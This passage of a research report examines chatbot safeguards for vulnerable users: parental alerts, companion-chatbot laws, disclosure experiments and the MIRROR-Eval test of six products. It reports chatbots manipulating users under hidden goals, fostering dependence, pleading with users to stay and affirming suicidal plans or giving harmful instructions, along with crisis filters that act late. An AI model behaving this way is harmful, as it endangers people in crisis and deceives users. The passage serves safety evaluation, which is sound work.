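A better default would still leave parents much of that choice. Ambrose mentions that Meta bars teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves, so a teenager stays protected even if the parent does nothing. Quiet hours protect a teenager only if a parent sets them. Parents who know about the feature can make the same decision either way, so the default mainly affects families in which nobody is paying attention. The protection still depends on Meta knowing which users are teenagers.

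### When a parent should be told

Parents and professionals disagree about how much of young people's chatbot conversations parents should see. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology. The interviewees saw extracts from young people's real conversations on Character.AI, then were asked what was risky and what should happen next.

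Parents tended to judge a conversation by a single event, such as one mention of suicide or a flirtatious line. Many wanted alerts about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters as well as crises. The experts looked for patterns over time and wanted to involve parents only in serious cases such as suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm. For lesser problems, they preferred to offer the teenager a helpline or a professional to talk to. Both groups wanted alerts to explain the context and advise parents on how to discuss it with their teenager, without including raw transcripts.

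OpenAI's policy is close to the experts' position, since it reserves alerts for serious concerns. But not all the experts wanted to wait for a pattern. One thought any mention of suicide should be reported, as it would be in counselling. Another would first offer a helpline, then tell parents if the mentions continued. The explicit disclosures in the institute's test would have met the first expert's standard immediately.

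The experts worried most that surveillance would stop teenagers from confiding in anyone. One doubted that any young person would willingly use a platform that logged everything for their parents. Yu and colleagues also cite research in which 76% of children's reviews of parental-control apps gave one star, although children who were content with an app had less reason to review it. The study included no teenagers, and it had too few participants to show how common each view is, though it can show why people disagree.

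Involving some parents can make a child less safe. The experts warned that certain parents would overreact or lack the skills to help, and Ambrose accepts that access to chat logs is risky for children whose parents "do not have their best interests in mind". One of the institute's invented teenagers lived with an abusive father and feared what he would do if he found out, so even an alert that worked perfectly could harm her.

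Letting either the parent or the teenager unlink their accounts allows a teenager to escape supervision that might save their life, but it also benefits teenagers whose parents might use an alert against them. OpenAI could reduce this conflict by letting teenagers nominate another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, as adult users already can. Someone would have to check that the nominated adult was safe, which is harder for a teenager's contact than for an adult's.

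## Warnings, reminders and user education

Parental controls and alerts let a second person step in, but a warning relies on the user alone to act. Even so, warnings are a central part of the companion chatbot laws that New York and California passed in 2025. Experiments suggest that telling people a chatbot is not human has very little effect, while telling them something they didn't know can have a much larger one.

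### What the two laws require

New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. The table compares their main requirements, based on California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) and *§ 1701. Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). The information on New York's penalties comes from Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

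| | New York | California (SB 243) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice to adults | At the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues | Only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human |
| Notice to minors | Same as adults | If the company knows the user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, then at least every three hours repeat that it is not human and suggest a break |
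| Crisis protocol | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm in what the user says, and a referral to a crisis service | Measures to stop the chatbot producing suicide or self-harm content, and a referral if the user expresses suicidal thoughts |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

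Adults in California therefore get much less than adults in New York. An earlier version of SB 243 would have given everyone the three-hourly reminder. According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments limited the reminder to known minors and replaced outside audits with self-reporting, which lost the bill some support. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply the "reasonable person" test, so cautious companies may notify everyone.

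Few people will see a reminder that appears every three hours, since the average Character.AI user spent about 75 minutes a day on the app. Those who do see it may be the people most in need of help, but they will already have been talking for three hours.

California will soon replace its reminder requirement. On 10 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after a teenager who died by suicide, as Lecher reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires companies to repeat the AI notice periodically during long conversations with minors, in language suited to a child. It also limits minors to one hour per session unless a parent changes the setting. These duties start in July 2027. The repeal of the old requirement has no such delay and would normally take effect on 1 January,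 so for six months California might not require companies to give minors any reminders.

The crisis referrals in both laws are helpline messages of the kind a classifier triggers. From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how many referrals they issued. That figure won't indicate whether anyone called the helpline.

### From seeing a notice to acting on it

A warning protects a user only if they see it, understand it, believe it, remember it at the moment of danger and act on it. Some users fail at each of these five steps. If four in five get through each one (an invented figure), about a third get through all five.

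The lonely 16-year-old from the earlier example is talking to a companion after midnight when a notice appears saying that the companion is not human. The teenager has known this since installing the app. The first four steps were complete before the notice appeared, so it can help only with the last step, but it doesn't suggest anything to do. California's reminder is slightly better because it suggests a break. Neither state's notice mentions the likely dangers, such as a companion that agrees with everything the teenager says or gradually takes the place of friends.

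Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a notice of this kind on 1,500 British adults, who each had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for a government policy. One group saw no notice. Another saw a card before the conversation and a banner during it, both labelling the content as AI-generated. In the labelled group, 97.8% remembered the label afterwards, yet the chatbot shifted their opinions by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 12.6 points in the group without a label. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot.

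This is evidence that the label failed, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had decided in advance that an effect smaller than 3.7 points would be negligible, and their results ruled out anything larger. The label probably failed because it told participants nothing new. In every group, including the one without a label, 98–99% of participants said they had been talking to an AI.

The experiment measured opinions after one conversation about politics, which is very different from a months-long relationship. It did not measure dependence or harm. Someone absorbed in a romance with a companion chatbot might know that it is artificial and still benefit from an interruption.

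A disclaimer may matter more when the chatbot itself makes it. *CompanionSim* (2026) collected Americans' ratings of chatbot behaviour and found that people liked a chatbot less and had less confidence in its abilities when it described itself as an AI. The study did not report a similar fall in emotional trust, which is probably closer to dependence than liking or confidence is. The ratings also don't measure whether people would use the chatbot less.

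### The argument that reminders could do harm

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, made the best-known case against reminders in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. They think reminders may fail to prevent dependence and could hurt isolated users. The paper reports no new experiment. The table separates the evidence they cite from what they infer. It is based on UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* and Higley's *Ask the expert* (2026), an interview with Campos-Castillo.

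| Evidence they cite | What they infer about reminders |
| --- | --- |
| Several studies in which people attached to chatbots already knew they were not human | Reminders will probably not prevent attachment |
| Research suggesting that people confide in chatbots because a machine won't judge them or gossip, and that confiding strengthens attachment | Reminders could encourage people to confide more and so become more dependent |
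| Research in which users took comfort from a companion but felt sad that it was not human | Reminders could make isolated people feel more alone |
| The final message of a young person who died by suicide, which expressed a wish to join the chatbot | In extreme cases, reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts |

Other research supports the claims in the left-hand column. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, found that people attached emotional significance to conversations with chatbots they knew were artificial. In *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026), people who saw AI as clearly non-human and also felt that it followed their way of thinking had about 11 times a baseline group's odds of sharing deeply personal matters with it. This finding is a correlation and combines two perceptions, so it doesn't show that reminding people that AI is non-human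 would make them confide more.

The inferences are much less certain, and the first two are hard to reconcile. If a reminder fails because users already know what it tells them, it shouldn't make them confide more either. It could do so only by bringing the fact to mind at a particular moment, but then it might also weaken their attachment.

Supporters of New York's law rely on this effect. Bores, a member of the state Assembly, told Gothamist in *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human, and that a reminder "interrupts that process". Neither Bores nor the two researchers can point to an experiment that randomly assigned companion users to receive reminders or not. They disagree about how a reminder affects someone who already knows they are talking to an AI, and a few weeks of testing on a real companion app could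 largely settle the question.

The distress argument doesn't have the same problem, since a reminder of something people already know can still be painful. A person whose only regular conversation is with a chatbot could well feel worse after reading that nobody is there. How common or lasting this is is unknown. The link to suicide is the most speculative part, because it rests on individual cases. Campos-Castillo told Higley that two teenagers who died had both written a phrase from an online community interested in moving to other realities, but said it was unclear whether that interest led to risky chatbot use or outside stress explained both.

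The wording of the notice also matters. Higley's interview quotes New York's law as requiring a statement that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", and reading this might be particularly painful for someone in love with it. The enacted section doesn't contain that phrase and requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human. It makes no exception for someone in distress, so the notice, required every three hours, could appear during a suicidal conversation. Laestadius wants research on when companies should send reminders and when to pause them.

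The difference between the two states' laws offers a way to study this. Companies must notify adults in New York every day they use a companion, but don't have to notify most adults in California. A company that shows notices only where the law requires them could compare how time on the app and signs of distress changed in the two states, using New Yorkers' records from before November 2025 as a baseline. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

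### Data & Society's criticism

Data & Society, an American research institute, reached a similar view of the notices after more than a year of interviews about emotional support with chatbot users, therapists, developers and others. In *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, Oduro (2026) reports that participants were generally not confused about what chatbots are. They turned to chatbots when alone, often to talk about shame, grief or relationships they felt unable to discuss elsewhere. Oduro concludes that telling people the chatbot isn't human is not the most effective way to reduce isolation or harm, although bills in Rhode Island, Illinois, Missouri, Pennsylvania and Washington all rely on such notices.

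Oduro's main complaint is that most of these laws restrict a chatbot's design only for minors, so adults get a notice, the crisis protocol and little else. The article recommends limits for users of all ages on features that encourage dependence, such as discouraging people from leaving. It also proposes "downshifts", in which the chatbot becomes less engaging after a certain time. In the hierarchy, these proposals are engineering guards rather than warnings. The interviews support the claim that users aren't confused, but they didn't test whether the notices or the proposed design limits reduce harm.

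Oduro would keep disclosure and calls for regular reminders, shown during emotionally heavy exchanges, that explain a chatbot's limitations, its mental health risks and the signs of dependence. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that reminders would do the most harm at these moments, but they have in mind a message that says only that the companion isn't human. A message describing the signs of dependence might be easier to accept. No one seems to have tested either kind during such exchanges.

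### Disclosures with new information

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, which named the policy it would argue for, described its method and told it to hide its goal. The chatbot shifted this group's opinions by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. Participants argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they didn't end it sooner. They wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no notice.

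A warning can therefore work if it changes how people interpret the conversation. But the protection was far from complete, since people who had read that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and had been instructed to hide it still moved 6.3 points toward its position. Changing the chatbot's instructions would have addressed the cause.

Warnings during the conversation had a larger effect in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Some of them used DISARM, an interface that labelled manipulative tactics in the chatbot's replies, such as flattery or appeals to authority. It highlighted the words involved and explained what hidden incentive they might serve. Participants who used DISARM shifted their beliefs 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than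 those who didn't, and judged the chatbot less ethical and less reliable.

Design made a considerable difference. Before the experiment, the team tried an early version on 12 people, who made most use of short tags directly under a message. Few used a detailed side panel, which they found overwhelming. The warnings added little when the chatbot's manipulation was obvious, so the team made it subtler for the main experiment. This fits the result for the AI label, since in both cases people gained little from being told what they could already see.

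DISARM is the best evidence so far that a warning can protect chatbot users, but it measured beliefs after a short conversation, not harm. The test also favoured the warning, because the researchers had built the chatbot to manipulate people. Users of a companion that flatters them or pleads with them to stay enjoy the relationship, and may not want to hear a warning about it. The company would also be warning users about its own product. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that a disclosure of purpose can mislead if it depends on what the company chooses to report, and argue that such disclosures should be binding and auditable.

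When a companion chatbot produces a plea for the user not to leave, the app could display a warning that the company profits when users stay longer. Nobody appears to have tried this. It would require software that detects such pleas, and a company with that software could remove the pleas instead.

### Safety Nudges and break reminders

The most realistic test covered two weeks of people's ordinary chatbot use. For *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that sends each exchange with ChatGPT or Claude to a second AI model. The model checks for 14 kinds of problem, including flattery, false confidence and chatbots presenting themselves as having feelings. If it finds one, a coloured label appears under the reply, and the user can click it for an explanation. The label doesn't block or change anything.

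Forty-five Americans who used chatbots for at least an hour a day completed the study. The extension recorded problems silently in the first week and showed the labels in the second. Nearly all participants said they had become more aware of the risks. One reported putting less emotion into messages after noticing how often the chatbot flattered them. But the researchers saw no clear change in behaviour when another AI model compared what people wrote after flagged replies in each week.

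The result fits the workplace finding that training improves knowledge much more than it improves safety, but it is weak evidence that such warnings fail. With 45 people, one week of labels and no control group, the study could easily have missed a modest change. It also didn't measure dependence, distress or any other harm. Awareness did rise, but participants were paid up to $100, including up to $40 for feedback on the labels, so they had more reason than most people to read them.

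The study does reveal two practical problems. First, the extension flagged 44% of replies in the second week, mostly for minor concerns such as a possible factual error. People who see warnings that often may soon stop reading them, including the important ones. The underlying model also agreed with the researchers about whether a conversation contained a problem only 75% of the time, although an independent person did no better, at 71%. Second, the extension can only help people who choose to use it. Of 134 people who met the entry requirements, only 45 installed it properly and completed both weeks, despite the payment. An unpaid user who is already attached to a chatbot seems even less likely to install software that criticises it.

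There is less evidence on break reminders, and no published experiment appears to have tested them in a companion chatbot. *Wearable AR for Restorative Breaks* (2026) compared four kinds of break in 16 young adults, and nine ranked an ordinary break reminder last for long-term use. Some called it monotonous and easy to ignore, and its countdown made them anxious about time. The study measured preferences about general breaks, so it provides little evidence on whether a reminder would get a teenager to stop using a companion chatbot at midnight. TikTok's dismissible time limit is a closer comparison, and it barely reduced use.

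### Teaching people about chatbots

Education is meant to prepare people in advance. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, propose lessons modelled on vaccination. A teacher would first explain how chatbots work, why they sometimes invent facts and why people tend to see a mind in anything that talks. The class would then study a small, harmless example. The teacher might show an AI-written essay on *Hamlet* and point out that it analyses a scene that doesn't exist.

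The idea comes from research on misinformation. In one set of studies that Reinecke and colleagues cite, people who watched videos that demonstrated and then explained common manipulation techniques were less willing to share manipulative posts afterwards. Some benefits of this approach lasted beyond the lesson. The lessons can also teach students how often chatbots make mistakes, since students usually know only that mistakes happen.

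Reinecke and colleagues did not test the lessons and say research is needed to find out whether they work. The lessons are also aimed at students who trust false information, and a student who learns to check a chatbot's references might still fall in love with it. No trial appears to have measured whether any kind of AI education reduces emotional dependence, delusions or self-harm, so there is no evidence either way.

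A lesson more relevant to companion chatbots could teach students to recognise the tactics that DISARM labels. Students might see examples of a companion making someone feel guilty for leaving, then practise ending the conversation. The fourth step, remembering, would be the difficult one. DISARM's warnings appeared beside the manipulative message, whereas students would have to remember the lesson weeks later, perhaps late at night when they are upset. A fair trial would therefore follow students for months and record how they used companions, instead of quizzing them at the end of the class.

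Parents may be easier to teach because they aren't attached to the chatbot themselves. Adam's Law requires companies to promote parental controls through reminders and tutorials. From 2028, companies must also test every two years whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. This at least checks the first two steps, seeing and understanding, which most notice requirements don't require companies to check.

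### The case for warnings

Warnings are cheap, since a company can add a line of text in an afternoon, and they can reach every user at once. If a notice helped just one in every 1,000 users of a service with 20 million, it would help 20,000 people at almost no cost. But if it also upset two in every 1,000, it would upset 40,000. Low cost therefore justifies a warning only after someone has checked that it does little harm, and nobody has checked this for the reminders that New York requires.

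Warnings, reminders and user education also leave people free to choose, unlike a ban or a forced change of model. For adults, information may be the only protection a legislature is willing to require. Respect for choice is a reason to give people information they can use. A notice that a companion chatbot isn't human gives most adults no information about the risk they are taking, but a description of the signs of dependence might help them decide whether to continue.

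The existing notices make most sense for people who believe they are talking to a human. Thongbue Wongbandue, for example, left home to meet a woman who did not exist, though nobody can know whether a clearer notice would have stopped him. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 1–2% of participants did not say that they had been talking to an AI, and some of them may have answered carelessly. Even so, 1% of 20 million users would be 200,000 people. The share could be higher among young children or people with dementia or psychosis, whom an online survey of adults is unlikely to reach.

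A notice at the start of a conversation can help this group by giving them a fact they lack. Someone with a failing memory may need the notice repeated. New York's rule would cover these people, but California's might not cover an adult with dementia, because it depends on whether a reasonable person would be misled.

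## How six chatbots are protected and how they respond to suicidal users

Companies rarely rely on a single control. ChatGPT, for example, combines newer models, a crisis guard, parental settings and helpline messages. Comparing six products shows which levels of the hierarchy companies prefer. A 2026 test of the same six suggests that published safeguards poorly predict how a chatbot will answer a suicidal user.

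### What the companies have published

The table sorts each product's measures by level of the hierarchy. Training that changes how a model treats everyone counts as substitution, and training that makes a model respond to a crisis counts as an engineering guard. The table omits minimum ages below 18 because they do nothing for teenagers.

Most entries come from the companies' own pages. Anthropic has published a protocol on suicide and self-harm for Claude, and *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes Google's measures for Gemini. Grok's maker, long known as xAI, is called SpaceXAI in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* and SpaceXSI in its *Terms of Service* (2026). The entry on Grok's Kids Mode comes from *Grok safety*, a guide for parents by Internet Matters. The Character.AI entries are measures the company had announced by November 2025.

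| Product | Elimination | Substitution | Engineering guard | Administrative control | Warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | None found | Newer models in place of GPT-4o | Training to refer users in crisis; content limits for teenagers | Linked parent accounts, quiet hours, alerts, Trusted Contact | Helpline numbers and a "Help is available" message |
| Claude | No access for under-18s | Newer models trained to flatter less | Training to refer users in crisis; classifier that triggers a banner | Review of accounts that may belong to minors | Banner with helplines and a safety plan |
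| Gemini | None found | Training not to reinforce false beliefs | Crisis detection; limits on acting as a companion to minors | None in Google's April 2026 update | One-touch link to a helpline |
| Grok | None found | None found | Training to refuse help with self-harm; filters on "some deployment surfaces" | Parental permission for ages 13–17; optional Kids Mode | No separate crisis message found |
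| Character.AI | No open-ended chat for under-18s | Scripted Stories for under-18s | Block on sexual dialogue with minors | Reports to parents | Helpline link; reminder after an hour |
| Replika | No access for under-18s | Retraining on safer sample answers | Classifier that swaps in scripted replies about self-harm | None found | Notice at sign-up; "Get Help" button |

Guards and warnings are the most common levels of protection. Every product has at least one guard, and all but Grok have a helpline message, link or button separate from the chatbot's reply. A company can add these to an existing product without changing what it sells. New York and California also require companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis service, which is probably part of the reason these protections are so common.

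Three of the products use elimination for minors by keeping them out of open-ended chat, but none of the six companies seems to have withdrawn a hazardous kind of conversation from adults on its own initiative. Replika came closest when it removed erotic role-play in 2023, after a regulator's ruling. Products other than ChatGPT also have few administrative controls. Claude and Replika need parental settings less because they don't admit minors, but their adult users appear to have nothing like ChatGPT's Trusted Contact.

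The three age limits depend on weak checks. Claude's users must affirm that they are 18 or over. Anthropic says its classifiers flag users who say they are younger, and it disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. It is also developing a classifier for subtler signs of age. When a Replika user mentions being underage, the app either temporarily suspends access or asks for the date of birth again, which gives a child another chance to enter a false one. Hwb, the Welsh Government's education site, warns that Replika does not verify ages. Grok allows teenagers with a parent's consent, but Common Sense Media calls its age checks weak.

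Replika's entries are the least certain because most of them come from an undated post. The post is probably several years old, since in it Replika discusses adopting the training method that had made ChatGPT successful. Australia's eSafety Commissioner still lists the post among Replika's key safety links, and there appears to be no newer protocol.

### Differences between the crisis messages

Products with similar entries in the table can treat a user in crisis quite differently. On Claude, a system separate from the chatbot scans the conversation and shows a banner when it detects possible suicidal thoughts. The system also responds to fiction about suicide and to people worried about a friend. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the company would rather offer help unnecessarily than miss someone who needs it.

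The banner also links to a five-minute safety plan from Koko, a non-profit, in which users list their warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. This could help someone who isn't ready to call a stranger, though Anthropic says people should ideally make the plan when they feel steadier.

Users can dismiss Claude's banner, which then stays hidden for about two hours. This reduces the risk that people learn to ignore it, but someone whose condition worsens during that time depends on Claude's own replies for another referral. Once Gemini detects a crisis, it instead keeps the option to call, text or chat with a helpline available for the rest of the conversation. Neither company seems to have published how many people use these links, so outsiders can't tell which design works better.

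OpenAI can show small messages such as "Just checking in" in response to what a user types or to web pages the user opens in its Atlas browser. Replika has a "Get Help" button, but the user must press it and choose "I am in crisis". On its help page, Replika tells people in crisis to leave the app and call emergency services.

Replika's scripted replies are, in principle, a stronger control than its button. When its classifier detects self-harm, prepared text replaces the model's reply, so the model can't improvise something dangerous. But this works only if the classifier detects the self-harm. xAI doesn't say in the model card which versions of Grok have its filters, so it's unclear whether a given version has them at all.

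### A test of 960 simulated crises

The broadest comparison of these products is *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Its test, MIRROR-Eval, uses the public versions of the chatbots, including any instructions and filters the companies have added. Many earlier tests used the underlying models alone.

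The researchers wrote six personas: a girl of 13, a boy of 17, a man of 19, a woman of 26, a man of 42 and a widow of 68. Each had a version with suicidal thoughts but no plan, and a version with an explicit plan. A language model played the personas in 20-turn conversations. On Character.AI, the personas talked to three characters (a best friend, a therapist and a "bully cheerleader"), so there were eight configurations across the six products. Between May and July 2026, the team collected and scored ten conversations for each combination of configuration, persona and version, for a total of 960.

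Another model, GPT-5.4, then checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours. These include agreeing that the user's situation is hopeless, shaming the user, discouraging professional help and presenting the chatbot as better than friends or family. One reply could count more than once. The table gives the share of conversations with at least five harmful behaviours, and the average number per conversation at each stage. (The averages add up the paper's counts for each behaviour, and differ from its stated totals by up to about 0.3.)

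| Configuration | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours | Average number, suicidal thoughts | Average number, explicit plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% | 12.2 | 17.8 |
| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% | 14.8 | 19.7 |
| Character.AI, friend | 85.0% | 10.6 | 21.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 9.0 | 15.1 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 6.1 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 5.5 | 3.7 |
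| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The most worrying difference appeared when users had a plan. GPT-5.5 and Gemini became safer, while Grok and both companion apps became much worse. In 170 of the companion apps' 240 conversations at this stage, the chatbot did at least one of the three most dangerous things on the list: making suicide sound attractive or normal, helping the user move towards it, or giving harmful instructions. In about a quarter of the 240, it did all three.

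The friend character did about as badly as the bully, so it is hard to blame the results on a few hostile characters that a sensible user would avoid. The therapist is also a popular type of character. Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) found enough popular "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI to test five of the most used.

Even the two safest products showed at least one harmful behaviour in nearly half of conversations (48.3% for GPT-5.5 and 46.7% for Claude Sonnet 5). About three-quarters of GPT-5.5's total came from the model presenting itself as a substitute for other people, which suggests that a model can handle an immediate crisis well while still encouraging dependence.

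The gap between Claude and GPT-5.5 is also less clear than it looks in the table. Out of 120 conversations each, Claude had 12 with five or more harmful behaviours and GPT-5.5 had 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test counts all harmful behaviours equally, but the order reverses if we count only the three most dangerous. GPT-5.5 had about one instance of these in its 120 conversations, while Claude had about 36, including seven of harmful instructions. However, the judge was itself an OpenAI model, and nobody has checked whether it was more lenient towards GPT-5.5.

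A low rate can still affect many people when a product is widely used. Replika has about 542,000 monthly users, according to *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026). If 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, and 16.7% of their conversations went as badly as the simulated ones, that would be about 200,000 people a week. Simulated rates don't transfer directly to real users, but the calculation shows why a regulator should consider exposure as well as the hazard, and shouldn't look only at companion apps.

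### Recognising a crisis and replying safely

MIRROR-Eval scored a chatbot's recognition of a crisis separately from the safety of its replies. A chatbot generally counted as recognising a crisis if its replies matched the seriousness of at least 60% of the messages that showed risk. Grok recognised the crisis in 85.0% of conversations but showed five or more harmful behaviours in 82.5%, so it must have done both in at least two-thirds of them.

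In one conversation, the widow told Grok that she sometimes wished God would take her. Grok acknowledged her exhaustion, called a later thought about dying "honest, not bad", declined to suggest a doctor and offered to talk again at three in the morning. The judge scored the risk as recognised but counted 27 harmful behaviours over the conversation. In another conversation, Grok gave the 13-year-old girl two crisis lines but told her in the same reply that she was allowed to wish she could vanish.

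Across the four general chatbots, recognition correlated only weakly with harmful replies (−0.165, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Liao and colleagues conclude that recognition and safer replies "moved together" in these models, which overstates this weak correlation.

Developers usually judge engineering guards by how many crises they catch, but the chatbot's reply also matters. A more sensitive classifier would have done little to improve Grok's replies if it only passed the warning to a model that then agreed with the user. The guard that Areias and colleagues tested handles this problem better because it gives the chatbot instructions on how to reply.

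A guard can also fail by acting late and only briefly, as it did in one Character.AI conversation. A man had described preparations by the eighth turn, but the app's content filter did not interrupt until the eighteenth. The conversation resumed in the next turn, and the character kept elaborating on the man's plan. This is like a machine's interlock allowing a restart while the guard is still open, which would defeat its purpose. The app never offered a crisis resource.

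Replika's scripted replies should have prevented the worst answers, but when the simulated widow said she was about to act on her plan, Replika in effect wished her a peaceful night. The classifier may have missed the message, or Replika may no longer use the system described in its old post.

The companion apps and general chatbots differed even more in referrals to outside help than in harmful behaviour. When users had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the companion apps gave a crisis referral in 5.4% of conversations and the general chatbots in 82.9%. When users had a plan, the figures rose to 17.9% and 96.7%.

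Companion apps showed less non-judgemental listening than general chatbots, even though people use them for comfort. When users had suicidal thoughts, the judge found an average of 6.8 instances of it per conversation on the companion apps and 11.3 on the general chatbots.

### Teenage personas on apps closed to minors

A third of the conversations used a teenage persona, either the 13-year-old girl or the 17-year-old boy. Character.AI had ended open-ended chat for minors six months before testing began, and Claude and Replika don't allow minors. Five of the eight configurations were on these three products, so in 200 conversations a teenage persona used a chatbot that should have been unavailable to teenagers.

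Liao and colleagues do not report what ages they gave when they set up the accounts. The simplest explanation is that they registered as adults. If so, the results show what happens to a teenager who has got past the age check, but not how well the checks work.

When the girl and boy had a suicide plan, the companion apps averaged 16.0 harmful behaviours per conversation with the girl and 18.3 with the boy. The general chatbots averaged 6.2 with the girl and 5.1 with the boy. These figures support the case for keeping minors out of companion apps and for better age checks.

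Testing ChatGPT and Gemini with adult accounts could miss the extra protections that both have for users they identify as minors. OpenAI launched its mode for teenagers in August 2026, after the researchers had collected their data, so parents can't use the GPT-5.5 results to judge how well that mode works.

A better test would register some accounts as minors and others as adults, have the simulated teenager reveal their age partway through, and record whether the company restricted or closed the account. It could also vary how the teenager behaves. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) does this with scenarios written by clinicians, keeping the details fixed while changing how openly the teenager confides and how they react to refusals and suggestions. It scores missed chances to help as well as harmful replies, which matters because a teenager who confides little may give a chatbot only one or two chances.

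### How much weight the results can bear

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large to be due to chance, but the exact percentages are uncertain. A simulated user doesn't leave, call a friend or lose patience as a real one might. The personas lived in Singapore and sometimes used Singlish, the local colloquial form of English, which some models may understand better than others.

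GPT-5.4 judged every conversation, so it could have made the same mistakes throughout. Six experts largely agreed with the definitions of the behaviours, but they did not grade transcripts, so their approval doesn't show that the model applied the definitions correctly. Two of the six rejected the original definition of "substituting professional care", which the team then revised. When users had a plan, the companion apps' count for that behaviour rose from 2.0 to 5.8 per conversation, the largest increase of any behaviour. The main result holds without it, as the companion apps would average about 13 harmful behaviours at that stage, compared with about four for the general chatbots.

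The recognition scores should be read more cautiously, because a chatbot that missed even one message about a suicidal plan could not receive full credit for the conversation. Full recognition on Character.AI fell from 62–88% when users had only suicidal thoughts to 17–28% when they had a plan, and Claude's fell from 100% to 77%. Part of these drops probably comes from the stricter rule.

The scores may also leave out some of what real users would see. The judge graded the chatbot's replies, but a separate system produces Claude's crisis banner. If the transcripts omitted such banners, the scores would understate how often users were pointed towards help, though they would still be accurate for the chatbot's own replies.

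Liao and colleagues say that their test data can't separate the effects of instructions, training, product design and other controls. The products with an age limit, which include Claude and the two companion apps, range from the best result to the worst. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all detect crises and display helplines, yet Gemini had at least twice the others' rate of seriously harmful conversations. To learn what a guard contributes, a company would have to run the same conversations with the guard on and off, as Areias and colleagues did.

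### Other audits and newer models

Other comparisons mostly agree about Grok. Common Sense Media (2026) found that it discouraged professional help and directed users to resources or trusted adults only after the most explicit mentions of self-harm. Researchers also tested five models, including Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on delusions, romantic attachment and suicide, according to Developments Today's *AI safety concerns are moving beyond bias and misinformation*. IBTimes UK reported that Nicholls, one of the researchers, compared Grok to "an improv partner saying yes, and". Claude urged the deluded user to log off, and GPT-5.2 refused to write a letter based on the delusion.

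The evidence on Gemini is more mixed. Common Sense Media's *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) rated Gemini's versions for young people "High Risk", partly because they failed to recognise serious symptoms. In MIRROR-Eval, Gemini recognised the crisis in at least 96.7% of conversations at both stages. These results are compatible because suicidal statements are easier to recognise than early signs of illness, and Google changed its crisis features between the tests.

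Claude's good result also has limits. Common Sense Media says it provides crisis resources when users signal self-harm, but advises teenagers not to use it for emotional support because it often misjudges whether to inform them, listen to them or refer them to someone.

The results differ most clearly on GPT-5.5. It was among the safest models when personas spoke openly about suicide, but it scored no better than Grok 4.3 when Peart and colleagues spread signs of distress over an everyday conversation. The large gap between the two models in MIRROR-Eval may therefore disappear when a user never says outright that anything is wrong.

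Companies have replaced several of the tested models, and the best public information about the replacements comes from the companies. In xAI's own test of self-harm and crisis messages, Grok 4.6 failed 0.84% of the time, up from 0.50% for Grok 4.5. A model failed if it helped with self-harm, refused without directing the user to help, or missed what the user meant. These rates are not directly comparable with Grok 4.3's 82.5% on MIRROR-Eval, which also penalises a chatbot for agreeing that life is hopeless or for taking the place of friends, and counts failures over 20 replies. If Grok 4.6 failed independently on 0.84% of replies, about 15% of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one failure.

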